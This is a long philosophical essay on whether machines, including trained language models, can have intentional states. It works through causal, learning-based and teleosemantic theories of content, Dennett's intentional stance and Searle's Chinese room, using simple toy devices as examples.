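# Can a non-biological system have intentional states? Intentionality as internal connection in self-organising adaptive systems

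## What intentionality is, and what it would mean for it to be an internal connection

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, whereas a puddle is caused by rain but is not about it. Similarly, a fear of dogs is about dogs, and a wish for coffee is about coffee. Philosophers call beliefs, fears and wishes intentional states, along with perceptions, memories and plans.

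The modern discussion goes back to the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano, whose *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) revived a term from medieval scholasticism. Brentano held that every mental act contains an object, such as the thing judged or the thing loved. He added that nothing physical has this feature, and that intentionality therefore separates the mental from the physical. If he was right, a machine with intentional states would also have to have a mind. Many later philosophers and neuroscientists have instead tried to explain how a physical system, starting with the brain, could come to have intentionality, which leaves open whether other physical systems could have it too.

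Roderick Chisholm, who took up Brentano's thesis in the twentieth century, identified three odd features of the sentences people use to report such states. "Mary is thinking about Superman" can be true although Superman does not exist. "Mary believes that it is raining" can be true when it isn't raining. And Mary may believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can, although in the story they are one man. Ordinary physical relations don't have these features. If Mary kicks a ball, there has to be a ball, and if the ball is her brother's birthday present, she has kicked his birthday present. This is a problem for any attempt to explain aboutness in terms of cause and effect, because the object of a thought need not exist, and something that doesn't exist can't cause anything.

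### Intention, consciousness and intelligence

An intention, such as the intention to post a letter, is only one kind of intentional state. The belief that the post office is shut is equally about something, but it involves no plan. The confusion between intentionality and intention has a history. Thomas Aquinas used the Latin word in the thirteenth century for tending towards an end by some means, and the Berkeley neuroscientist Walter Freeman returned to that sense in *Emotion is Essential to All Intentional Behaviors* (2000), describing intentionality as the "stretching forth" of an organism into the world. Freeman attributes intentionality to animals because they pursue goals, whereas Brentano attributes it to minds because thoughts have objects.

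Some authors use both senses. In *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, Evers, Farisco and colleagues (2025) call awareness intentional in the sense of "directed to something", but in a footnote they explain intentionality as goal-oriented action, which they make part of their minimal condition for awareness. A state can be directed at something without involving a goal, as when someone idly remembers a beach. The question of whether a machine could have beliefs or perceptions concerns the wider sense, aboutness.

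Whether intentionality requires consciousness is disputed, so the requirement can't be part of the definition. Freeman reads Aquinas as holding that intent may or may not be conscious. Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, list intentionality as one of five key features of conscious experience, but they allow that these features need not be unique to it. *Biological Agency* argues, following the philosopher John Searle, that intentionality can only be conscious. It reasons that to stand in a meaningful relation to the world is to experience it, that experience requires a point of view, that a point of view has to be somebody's, and that there is no somebody without consciousness. The first step is harder to grant than the later ones because it assumes what opponents of this view deny. A person in dreamless sleep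 still seems to believe that Paris is in France, even though she isn't experiencing France.

Intentionality also differs from intelligence. A foolish belief about the tides is as much about the tides as an oceanographer's. *Interaction and Bio-Cognitive Order* treats intentionality and intelligence as two regulatory capacities that evolved inside organisms. Freeman, in *The Neurodynamics of Intentionality in Animal Brains*, relates them more closely. He describes intelligent behaviour as the flexible and creative pursuit of goals that arise within the animal, and intentionality as the concept that links brain dynamics to that pursuit. On both accounts, skill at a task is not enough to establish intentionality. For example, a pocket calculator divides faster than any person, but that alone is no reason to think that the digits mean anything to it.

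### Content, error and borrowed meaning

The content of an intentional state is what the state is about. *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy* equates a mental state's having intentionality with its being a representation, or having content. Content determines what it takes for a state to be accurate or satisfied. The belief that there is milk in the fridge is accurate if there is milk in the fridge, and a glass of milk satisfies the desire for one.

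Content is also distinct from the physical state that carries it. Pennartz and colleagues point out that a person can see fireworks explode while nothing in her brain is exploding. On their account, the brain interprets its inputs by inferring which outside objects gave off the light or sound that caused the changes at the senses, and this inference can be wrong.

The belief that there is milk in the fridge keeps its content even when someone has drunk the milk and the belief has become false. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, and a theory of content has to allow for it. *Modeling intentionality in the human brain* (Giotakos, 2023) repeats the principle that there is no representation where misrepresentation is impossible. The paper is a speculative one on psychiatric disorders, but the principle does not depend on its hypotheses, and many philosophers accept it.

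It is hard to explain in physical terms how an intentional state can be mistaken. Barandiaran and Rama observe in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* that nobody describes the movements of planets as correct or faulty, whereas it seems proper to say that an organ is working badly or that someone is mistaken. Physics describes what happens, but to call someone mistaken is to compare what happened with what should have happened. A physical explanation of intentionality therefore has to account for where that standard comes from.

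Some aboutness plainly comes from people. The needle of a fuel gauge is about the fuel in the tank because designers wired it to a float and drivers read it that way. If the needle sticks at "full" while the tank runs dry, it misrepresents the fuel level, but by the drivers' standard. Philosophers call such aboutness derived, and the printed word "milk" has it too. The driver's belief that the tank is full has original intentionality, because it needs no reader to give it meaning. Not all intentionality can be derived, since derived intentionality has to come from something that already has intentionality. Giotakos reports the philosopher Neander's assumption that original intentionality starts mostly with simple sensory representations. An occasional wrong reading is therefore little evidence that a machine has original intentionality, which would require a standard of correctness that belongs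 to the machine and does not come from its makers or users.

### Self-organisation, adaptation and attractors

The other terms come from the study of physical systems. A self-organising system is one whose order arises from interactions among its parts. Ripples on a dune are self-organised because they form as wind and sand grains interact, whereas a wall is laid out by a bricklayer. An adaptive system changes its own workings to cope with changes around it. A thermostat that always switches the heating on at the same fixed temperature is not adaptive, but one that measures how slowly the house warms up in January and starts the boiler earlier as a result is. Brains are both self-organising and adaptive, whereas the ripples are only self-organising and the second thermostat, whose order came from a factory, is only adaptive.

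An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. An egg box has many hollows, each one an attractor, and a push determines which one the marble ends up in. Freeman concluded from his analysis of brain activity that a stimulus selects the pattern of activity in the sensory cortex, but the individual's history with that stimulus determines what the pattern is. The stimulus is like the push, and experience has already shaped the hollows. Two animals with different pasts may therefore respond to the same sound with different patterns. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* describes how Freeman extended the idea to the future. Through its attractor dynamics, the brain extrapolates from past experience to possible future states that the animal might desire or fear, and these projections guide what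 it does now.

### The proposal and its four readings

This report combines these ideas in a working definition of its own. Intentionality is the ability of a self-organising system to make internal connections in response to external events. An internal connection is a lasting change inside the system that is caused by external events and alters how the system later responds. The definition does not require cells or experience, so if it is correct, machines could in principle have intentionality.

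The idea of an internal connection builds on familiar neuroscience. *Of intentionality and nervous systems* (2012), a blog essay, presents the usual account of learning, in which a nervous system adapts by building dependencies between its elements, so that the state of one neuron affects the states of others. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) describes the same process over a lifetime. About half of the synapses in an adult human brain form after birth, over some 25 years. The growing brain produces varied connections, keeps some and eliminates others, so each person's history shapes its wiring.

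Farisco and colleagues do not equate that process with intentionality. They mention machine intentionality as something artificial consciousness might one day make possible, which places consciousness before intentionality. The theory of synapse selection they draw on also implies that different experiences can produce different wiring but the same abilities, and a defender of the proposal needs to account for this. Two people who both believe the stove is hot may share no particular pattern of connections. If so, what a connection is about can't be determined from its place or shape, and would have to depend on what it does.

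Other authors have proposed similar ideas. Pennartz and colleagues write of the brain's "capacity for internal modeling of external events". This wording is close to the proposal's, but it requires a model, and they offer it as part of an account of consciousness. Teixeira and Pereira give action the role that the proposal gives connection. They trace aboutness to self-organised action in the course of evolution, and they take aboutness to include both the meaning of mental states and the projection of conscious content into the world.

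The word "ability" causes a difficulty because intentionality belongs to states, such as beliefs, while an ability belongs to a whole system. People with severe amnesia form few new lasting memories of events, but the childhood memories they retain are still about childhood. A neural network that stops learning after training is in a comparable position. The sensible solution is to say that a state owes its intentionality to connections the system has formed, whether or not it can still form more.

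Superman is a harder case because no event involving him ever reached Mary's brain. A defender can reply that events involving comics, capes and strong men did, and that the resulting connections combine. That may well be true, but the events that formed the connections do not by themselves determine what the combination is about.

How much the proposal claims depends on what "internal connection" means. The phrase has at least four readings, each of which adds to the requirements of the weaker ones.

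On the weakest reading, an event only has to leave a trace in the system. A household fuse passes this test. A surge of current melts the wire, the change lasts, and afterwards the fuse responds differently to a voltage. A river bed also passes, and unlike a fuse it is more or less self-organising. A flood cuts a channel, and later floods follow it. If this reading were right, any machine with a part that wears would have intentional states. The answer to the question would be yes, but it would teach us nothing about minds. The reading also leaves no room for error, since the melted wire cannot be wrong about the surge.

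The association reading requires a learned link between two kinds of event. For example, each time a user marks a message as junk, a spam filter raises the weights of the words in it, and later messages with those words go to the junk folder. The usual account of learning fits this reading best.

The next step up is a model, an internal structure from which the system derives predictions. A phone that uses its owner's habits to estimate when the battery will run down has a very small model. It may show three hours when the battery will last only two, so there is at least a forecast that events can confirm or refute. Two accounts of the brain belong at this level. Pennartz and colleagues describe the brain as making a best guess about the causes of its sensory input, and *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy* argues that neural assemblies have their representational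 role because they can predict or interpret events in the world.

The strongest reading requires the system to use its model to reach a goal. Some robot vacuum cleaners do this when they map a flat, work out a route to the charging dock, and take another if a chair blocks the first. Freeman (2008), in *Nonlinear Brain Dynamics and Intention According to Aquinas*, similarly describes brains that imagine possible futures and seek out sensory stimulation to select among them. But in a 2000 chapter he also made learning from the sensory consequences of one's own actions an essential part of intentionality, and he complained that theories in which stimuli imprint themselves on neural wiring explain poorly how a brain creates its own goals. A robot that corrects its map after a collision does some of this learning, but it doesn't create its own goal, since the manufacturer chose the dock. Kozma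 and Noack (2017), in *Freeman's Intentional Neurodynamics*, regard his K sets, a hierarchical model of brain structure and dynamics, as a suitable mathematical framework for essential aspects of intentionality.

So some ordinary household devices satisfy every reading, if we don't ask whose goal it is or require self-organisation. The disagreement over machines must therefore be about something the readings leave out, and a much simpler device can show what that is.

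### A unit that learns to respond to light

Take a single unit with two inputs, one for warmth and one for light. Write H = 1 when there is warmth and L = 1 when there is light, and 0 otherwise. The total input is

H + w × L,

and the unit fires when the total reaches 0.5. Warmth always contributes 1, so warmth alone is enough. The weight of light, w, starts at 0 and grows by 0.1 each time light and warmth coincide.

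At first, light alone contributes nothing and the unit doesn't fire. After four pairings, w is 0.4, which is still too low for light alone to fire the unit. The fifth pairing raises w to 0.5, and from then on light fires the unit without warmth.

The first pairing leaves a hidden trace. It changes w, but the unit still fires in exactly the same circumstances as before. Only the number of further pairings needed to change those circumstances is different. By the fifth pairing, the unit has an association between light and warmth. Is there also a model? An observer who sees the unit fire at a flash of light might use the firing to predict warmth, but nothing inside the unit registers whether the warmth arrives. The rule responds only to coincidence, so it does not record that light comes first. The unit has no goal.

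Now ask what the new connection is about. Several answers fit.

The firing might still mean "warm". It used to occur only when it was warm, and light, which now produces the same response, may have become a sign of warmth. In that case, the unit misrepresents when a cold lamp flashes. Or the firing might now mean "light or warmth", and then the flash causes no error, because there was light. It might mean only that the total input has reached 0.5, and then the unit can't be wrong unless it breaks. One could also take w as a record of the past, since dividing it by 0.1 gives the number of pairings so far, much as a tree's rings give its age. The threshold, the weight and the firing are the same under all these descriptions. The descriptions differ over whether a mistake has occurred, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which of them is right.

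The connection also doesn't reliably capture how the world is. For example, one unit might be in a greenhouse where light has appeared five times, each time with warmth. Another might be in a cellar where a lamp has gone on a hundred times and warmth has happened to coincide with it five times. Both units are in the same state, with w = 0.5, and both fire at light. If the connection has the content "where there is light, there is warmth", it is a good guide in the greenhouse but wrong nineteen times out of twenty in the cellar.

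It helps to change the rule slightly so that w also falls by 0.1, though never below 0, each time light appears without warmth. In the cellar, if no two of the five pairings come in a row among the hundred flashes, w never rises above 0.1 and light alone never fires the unit. The weight now depends on how reliably light comes with warmth. In the greenhouse, nothing changes until the cold lamp comes on after the fifth pairing. The unit then fires, but w drops to 0.4, so the next flash alone doesn't fire it.

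Calling that drop a correction, which implies that the firing meant "warm" and was false, assumes that the connection was supposed to go with warmth. The description has some appeal because the change now takes place in the unit, with no driver or designer reading a dial. But a sceptic can describe the drop as one more effect of light without warmth, which no more shows that the firing was wrong than a fuse's melting shows that the surge was wrong. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain what a connection is supposed to go with by looking at how learning recruits it to do a job.

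## How an internal connection could come to be about something

### Why correlation is not enough

Learning is part of the explanation because simpler explanations fail. The simplest, that an internal state represents whatever causes it, cannot account for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper has caused the state that cats usually cause, so on this theory the state means "cat or crumpled paper", and the person has made no mistake. Anything else mistaken for a cat would also become part of what the state means. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in 1987, and philosophers now call it the disjunction problem, after the "or".

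Replacing causes with correlations doesn't help, as the light-and-warmth unit shows. Suppose the unit is in the greenhouse, with the weight of light fixed at 0.5, and fires a hundred times. On 97 of those occasions it is warm. On the other three, someone shines a cold torch at it. Then

P(warmth | firing) = 0.97, but P(light or warmth | firing) = 1.

The total input also reaches 0.5 on all hundred occasions. If the firing is about the condition that goes with it most reliably, it isn't about warmth, and error is impossible, even when the torch causes the firing. More data wouldn't change this, because "light or warmth" can never be less probable than "warmth". If a probability of 0.95 is enough, all three conditions qualify. The figures then give no reason to prefer warmth, so the content is indeterminate.

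People can also misidentify something every time they see it. *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality* (van Hateren, 2020) gives the example of someone who doesn't know that hoverflies are flies and may call each one she meets a wasp. She has always had wasp thoughts when she saw either insect, yet she is wrong about the hoverflies. Some causes of a thought also have nothing to do with its content. When Mick's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his old cat, Scott's thought is about the cat, although Mick's talk caused it.

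Fodor tried to repair the causal theory without appealing to learning or evolution. He argued that shrews sometimes cause mouse thoughts, but only because mice do. If mice stopped causing mouse thoughts, shrews would stop too, whereas someone who learns to spot shrews can still recognise mice. A mouse thought caused by a shrew is an error because the shrew's power to cause it depends on the mouse's. In *Covariance II*, the philosopher Robert Cummins doubts that the dependence runs only one way. Shrews cause mouse thoughts because they look like mice. If shrews stopped causing them, it might be because looking like a mouse no longer triggered them, and then mice would stop causing them too.

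Fodor's test doesn't identify an error in the unit either, because neither link now depends on the other. If the warmth input is disconnected, the weight of light stays at 0.5, so the torch still fires the unit.

### Dretske's account of learned content

Dretske wanted a theory of thought that would tell a builder what to do. *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (Dretske, 1994) compares such a theory to a recipe. Just as a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient, a recipe for thought can't include anything that already has content, such as somebody's interpretation of the system. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, Dretske accepted Searle's point that following rules for manipulating symbols doesn't produce intentionality by itself. But he thought that an ordinary compass from a hardware shop has a simple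 kind of original intentionality, and he used this as his first ingredient.

A compass needle indicates north whether or not anyone reads it. For Dretske, a state R indicates a condition C if, given R and the right background conditions, the probability of C is 1. C need not cause R, and the regularity may be local. In his example, doorbells in a neighbourhood ring only when someone is at the door, so a ring indicates a visitor. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, a ring no longer indicates a visitor. Indication can't be false, because a ring without a visitor doesn't indicate one. Indication is therefore not enough for content.

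Learning is supposed to fill the gap. For example, the unit could be connected to a vent in the greenhouse. At first the firing has no effect on the vent, which a motor opens now and then at random. A second weight links the firing to the motor. It grows whenever the vent opens during a firing and overheated leaves cool, and it shrinks whenever an opening chills them. If it is warm each time the unit fires during this period, then after enough lucky openings the firing opens the vent by itself.

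On Dretske's account, the firing indicated warmth, and learning gave it control of a movement for that reason, since opening the vent would not have helped the leaves in cold air. The firing thereby acquired the function of indicating warmth, much as someone hired as a lookout because of her good eyesight acquires the duty of looking out. It can fail to perform that function. When a cold torch later sets off the unit, the firing occurs without warmth, and the vent opens by mistake. "Light or warmth" is no longer an equally good answer to what the firing is about, because openings in light without warmth would have weakened the link.

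A factory-set thermostat has the first ingredient. Its metal strip bends as the room cools, and the bending switches on the boiler. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske separated two questions about such a process. One is why the boiler came on at six this morning, and the answer is that the room got cold. The other is why the bending switches on the boiler rather than ringing a bell, and the answer is that an engineer who knew that the strip indicates temperature connected it that way. The connection exists because of what the engineer knew and wanted, so the strip's function is assigned and its content is derived. In the vent machine, nobody made the connection between firing and motor; it grew because the firing coincided with warm air.

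This goes further than Dretske's earlier view. In "Machines and the Mental" (1985), he said that machines and dogs can respond to meaningful signs, but that the meaning of the signs doesn't help explain what they do. One of his examples, discussed by the philosopher Ansgar Beckermann, is a dog that can sniff out marijuana but lacks the concepts it would need to believe that marijuana is there. But a sniffer dog learns its response through training, so the account of learned functions seems to credit the dog with more than Dretske did in 1985.

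Dretske similarly told Daniel Dennett in correspondence that it was logically possible to create an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. A robot would have to acquire it by learning. McNamara (1993), in *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?*, replies that a system may acquire a new state that represents something, or a state it already has may start to represent something. A manufacturer could therefore install states in advance that are bound to acquire a predictable content once the machine meets the world. If that is right, Dretske's condition requires some experience but not much learning of new structure.

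It is less clear whose standard the vent machine has learned to meet. Its designer decided that cooler leaves would strengthen the link and colder ones weaken it. A sceptic can say that the machine only found its own way to a goal somebody else set, so its error is still an error by the designer's standard. But the designer didn't decide what the firing would indicate, and may not even have known that light goes with warmth in that greenhouse. I would say that the machine's history determined which state met the standard the designer chose.

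Several objections don't depend on who set the goal. Dretske raised one of them with a kind of bacterium that lives in the sea and can't tolerate oxygen. It contains tiny magnets that align with the earth's field and steer it down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby makes the bacterium swim up to its death. Whether this is misrepresentation depends on the magnets' function. They are wrong if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but right if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. They indicate the mud only by indicating the field, so whatever selected them for one function also selected them for the other.

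Dretske responded that the learner must be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same distant condition. Then no fixed list of nearby signals can be what the state is about, because the list can always grow. The unit fails this test because it has only two inputs, so "the heat sensor or the light sensor is active" covers everything that could ever fire it. A machine that kept linking new cues to its vent, such as the smell of hot soil or the hour of the day, would come closer to passing. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so even an animal's list is eventually complete.

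On Dretske's account, a state can be wrong only after it has acquired its function, so there must be a point at which learning ends. Fodor attacked this idea, asking what marks that point. In a machine that goes on learning, it is hard to find. The strict definition of indication adds to the difficulty. If a single flash of the torch interrupts the training period, the firing no longer indicates warmth with a probability of 1, so learning can't have recruited it for doing so. A more relaxed definition would tolerate the flash but also readmit the rival conditions that the strict one excluded. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although the way it fails points to a better theory.

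### Teleosemantics and the problem of Swampman

Dretske's learning requirement also seems to exclude representations an animal is born with. Teleosemantics removes this restriction by giving natural selection the role that learning has in his account. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed versions of the theory in 1984, and Karen Neander later developed another.

These theories use "function" in a historical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early formula by Larry Wright: the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. Hearts make a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. The formula wrongly implies that if a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip has the function of conducting electricity. Later versions therefore require a process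 of selection. On these versions, a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts' pumping is the reason it exists. This gives the theory a way to explain error. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, notes this advantage and the controversial consequence that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts.

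Millikan holds that a state's content depends on how the state is used, not on what causes it. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau applies her distinction between producers and consumers to monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey produces a call and others respond to it. The call's content is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. If they climb a tree, which helps against leopards, the call is about a leopard, even if a rustling bush caused it this time. The same analysis applies inside a single head, where one part of the brain produces a state and another acts on it. On this analysis, the firing in the vent machine is a sign of warmth because the motor's response is useful when it is warm. Millikan also thinks Dretske put the function in the wrong place, because nothing in her own visual system could have the job of ensuring that visual states of a certain type, including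 those in other people's heads, go with red things.

The theory still leaves some content indeterminate. A frog snaps at flies and also at lead pellets, and the state in its visual system could mean "fly", "frog food" or "small dark moving thing". Evolution favoured the state because it led to food by responding to small dark moving things. Millikan takes the content to be food, since only food explains why snapping was useful. Neander takes it to be the small dark moving thing, since the frog's visual system evolved to respond to that, so on her view the frog makes no error about the pellet. Papineau expects fully determinate content only in creatures that have desires as well as beliefs. The theory therefore allows for error, but in simple cases it doesn't determine which responses are errors.

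A 1987 thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson tests the appeal to history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule replica of him, known as Swampman. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes many people's intuition that Swampman surely has thoughts, because it has eyes, organs and senses and would laugh if you tickled it. But it has no ancestors and has learned nothing. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* (2023) traces the conflict with this intuition to two claims, that representations depend on biological functions and that functions depend on history. Anyone who accepts both has to say that Swampman's first "thoughts" are about nothing.

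Millikan and Neander accept this. They argue that their theories describe what content really is, and that being able to recognise thoughts doesn't make people experts on the nature of thought, just as drinking water doesn't make them chemists. Dretske's recipe allows a similar reply, because a perfect copy of a hundred-dollar bill isn't money if somebody printed it in their basement. The reply works for banknotes because everybody knows why their origin matters, but it is harder to see what Swampman lacks when he asks for a glass of water, gets one and drinks it.

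*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) softens this result by drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a creature like Swampman can acquire content once it learns from feedback and builds up stable patterns of success and failure. The puzzle then applies only to Swampman's first hours. Van Hateren more radically gives up the dependence on history, deriving content from a process inside the organism that continually estimates the organism's evolutionary fitness, including its future prospects. A replica would have the same process, so its origin would matter less. Van Hateren admits that the process is a conjecture without independent evidence so far.

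When a company copies a trained network onto a thousand computers, each copy has the weights it has because those weights did well in training. The copies have the kind of history Millikan's theory requires, because on her theory functions pass from originals to reproductions. A less fanciful equivalent of Swampman would be a network with the same weights, produced by chance by a random-number generator. It would answer every question as the trained network does, but on a strictly historical theory only the trained network could mean anything by its answers.

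### Does training give a network a selection history?

A language model learns by predicting text. At each step, a training program compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual word, then changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't look much like natural selection, because there is usually no population of rival networks and the program calculates each change instead of relying on random mutation.

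Still, the resemblance may be close enough. The philosopher Justin Garson proposed in 2011 that a process can count as selection if it retains some items and loses others because of their effects, even if nothing reproduces. In training, a connection grows or shrinks according to how it is currently affecting the error. As a result, many of the finished network's connections are there because of what they did, which is roughly what Wright's formula requires. I find this part of the case fairly strong. It is harder to say what training selects the connections for.

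*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions, even without cameras or bodies.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives reasons to doubt that current models satisfy the second condition. It concludes that initial training on large amounts of text gives internal states the function of representing which words occur together. Later fine-tuning, in which people's examples and ratings adjust the model's answers, redirects these states towards representing what people believe.

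If a network learns from the logbook of a gardener who writes "hot" on every sunny day, even the cold ones, training strengthens whatever connections lead it to predict "hot" after "sunny". On a cold, bright morning in March, the prediction is false about the air but matches the logbook, which is what training checks it against. If people who share the gardener's belief then rate the network's answers, their ratings will reinforce the mistake. The vent machine would have done better in March, because the leaves would have chilled.

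A defender can point out that most logbooks are fairly accurate. "Hot" usually follows "sunny" in the log because sunny days usually are hot, so the weather partly explains why the connections exist. Training selects states that track the weather by selecting states that track words about the weather, so it is ambiguous which of the two the states represent, as it was with the bacterium and the magnetic field. If that ambiguity doesn't prevent a frog from representing food, it isn't obvious why it should prevent a language model from representing heat. One difference is that the frog went hungry when there was no food, whereas the network loses nothing when the log is wrong.

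Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes a related objection. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals without language, in which selection acted on feeding and fleeing. For language models, selection acts on whether the words are adequate, and human raters supply the connection to the world, so the model inherits that connection rather than having its own. This is a reasonable description of a model that learns only from text and ratings, but as an argument that such a model has no content at all, it may also rule out ordinary human beliefs. Most people know about Antarctica only from what others have said and written, yet their beliefs are still about Antarctica. Cojocariu can answer that people have contact with the world before they have language, and that words coordinate with this contact. The dispute is then over whether inherited connections must rest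 on some that the system has of its own.

The objection also has less force against machines that learn from results. When a robot arm practises until it can lift a cup, somebody has chosen the task, as somebody chose the leaves for the vent machine. But the arm's error signal comes from the cup, which its internal states have to track, rather than from a rater's opinion.

The function could also come from the designers' intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's outputs can be meaningful and true because its programmers designed it to answer questions with true sentences. That may explain why its sentences have truth values, but it gives the model only the kind of content a fuel gauge has, which depends on what the designers intended.

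*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to leave history out when assigning content to a model's internal states. *The Concept of Representation in ML* notes that a theory that bases content on evolution alone will struggle to account for what language models can represent. This counts against such theories only if the models do represent things, which is in dispute. Experiments on trained networks can show what information a state carries and what it does, but a historical theory also requires an explanation of why the state is there.

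### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought that philosophers were looking for a fact that doesn't exist. One can predict a chess computer's moves from its voltages or its program, but a human opponent usually assumes instead that the computer wants to win, has noticed her undefended queen, and will therefore take the queen. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes his definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". The definition doesn't mention cells or a history of learning.

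Dennett's best-known example against original intentionality is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a coin of the right weight and size goes in, the machine enters a certain state, which seems to mean "this is a US quarter". If a metal slug produces the same state, that state is an error. If the machine is then shipped to Panama, whose quarter-balboas the American mint struck from the same stock, the balboas become the right coins and an American quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the machine has changed. According to Dennett, what the state means in Panama depends on whether someone there chose the machine because it could detect balboas. If it arrived by accident, he holds, there is no fact about what its state means the first time it accepts a balboa.

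Most of his opponents would agree, because the drinks machine has only derived intentionality. Dennett then asked them to imagine someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has herself put into hibernation inside a giant robot, which must keep her alive until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, bargain with other robots and make plans that she never thought of. If no artefact can have original intentionality, even the robot's cleverest plans have only derived content, because it exists to serve its builder. But natural selection built human beings, and on Richard Dawkins's account they are machines for preserving their genes. If being a survival machine for something else makes the robot's intentionality derived, human intentionality should be derived too.

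This argument has a gap, because genes have no intentionality to pass on. Dennett recognised the problem and replied that natural selection can favour a design for a reason without representing that reason. Teleosemantics draws the opposite conclusion, that if a mindless process can give a brain content, then that content is original. But this doesn't restore the sharp distinction between people and machines, because training is also a mindless process.

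Dretske believed that an internal connection must get its function through learning to be about something. Dennett answered that if learning can give a connection a function, then natural selection can do the same for inborn wiring, and that neither process makes the function more definite than the history that produced it. If "food" and "small dark thing" explain the frog's success equally well, then for Dennett there is no further fact about which one the frog's state means. He thought the same of human thoughts when the evidence supports two interpretations equally. Many philosophers find this incredible in their own case. I seem to know whether I am thinking about horses or about horse-like animals, but Dennett would say that this feeling doesn't make it a fact that I mean one rather than the other.

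A common complaint about the intentional stance is that it admits too much. One could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to remain there. List expects many readers to find the definition "too interpretivist" because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. His own test is whether there are good explanatory reasons to see a system as an intentional agent. Dennett replied similarly to the lectern example, arguing that the beliefs add nothing because anyone could already predict that a heavy piece of furniture will stay put.

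In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett argues that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described in less space than it takes to list them. Suppose a thousand binary digits alternate between 0 and 1, except for ten mistakes. Instead of listing all the digits, one can write "alternate" and give the positions of the mistakes. Each position takes ten binary digits, so the positions take about a hundred in all. The pattern is real although it is imperfect, and it was there before anyone noticed it. A random sequence usually can't be shortened in this way. On this view, beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour that let an observer predict a great deal from very little, though with some mistakes.

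By this standard, the lectern has no beliefs. The light-and-warmth unit hardly does better, because saying "it fires when it thinks it is warm" is no shorter than describing its arithmetic, and is less accurate. The chess computer easily meets the standard. Dennett was willing to count even a thermostat as a believer of the simplest kind, because he saw no point at which real believers suddenly begin.

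This partly meets Dretske's demand for a recipe for intentionality that doesn't include intentionality as an ingredient. Whether a description saves space depends on the data and the description, not on whether anyone adopts a stance. But the same behaviour can usually be compressed in more than one way. Dennett allowed that two observers could attribute different beliefs to one person, each making different errors, and that both could be describing real patterns. On his theory, the same criteria determine whether machines and people have intentional states, and those criteria are looser than Dretske wanted for either. Anyone who thinks animals have intentional states in a stricter sense than machines do has to find a difference between what evolution does for an animal and what engineers and training do for a robot. One candidate is that an animal has to keep itself alive, so some things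 go well or badly for it regardless of what anyone else wants.

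## Arguments that only living systems have intentional states

The philosopher John Searle made the most famous argument against thinking computers, and it concerns programs rather than staying alive. He had in mind programs like those that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people would infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that the programs literally understood the stories.

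### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing such a program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. A rule book in English tells him which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols he receives, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches contain a script, a story and questions about it, and the people outside read the symbols he passes out as answers. With practice and a good enough rule book, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, and from outside they look as good as his answers to questions about English stories. But he understands the English stories and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about.

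Searle argues that running a program isn't enough for understanding Chinese. If it were, anyone who ran the program would understand Chinese, but Searle could run any such program without understanding a word. He concludes that a computer can't understand Chinese merely because it runs a program.

He later gave a more abstract version. Programs have only syntax, meaning rules that apply to symbols because of their shapes. Minds have semantics, or content. Syntax isn't enough for semantics, so programs aren't enough for minds. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of course notes, explains that syntax isn't enough because one formal system allows infinitely many interpretations. For example, many circuits in computer chips output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. Such a circuit computes "and" if high stands for "true", but it computes "or" if low stands for "true", because its output is low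 whenever at least one input is low. The voltages don't determine which reading is correct, just as the arithmetic of the light-and-warmth unit didn't determine what its firing meant.

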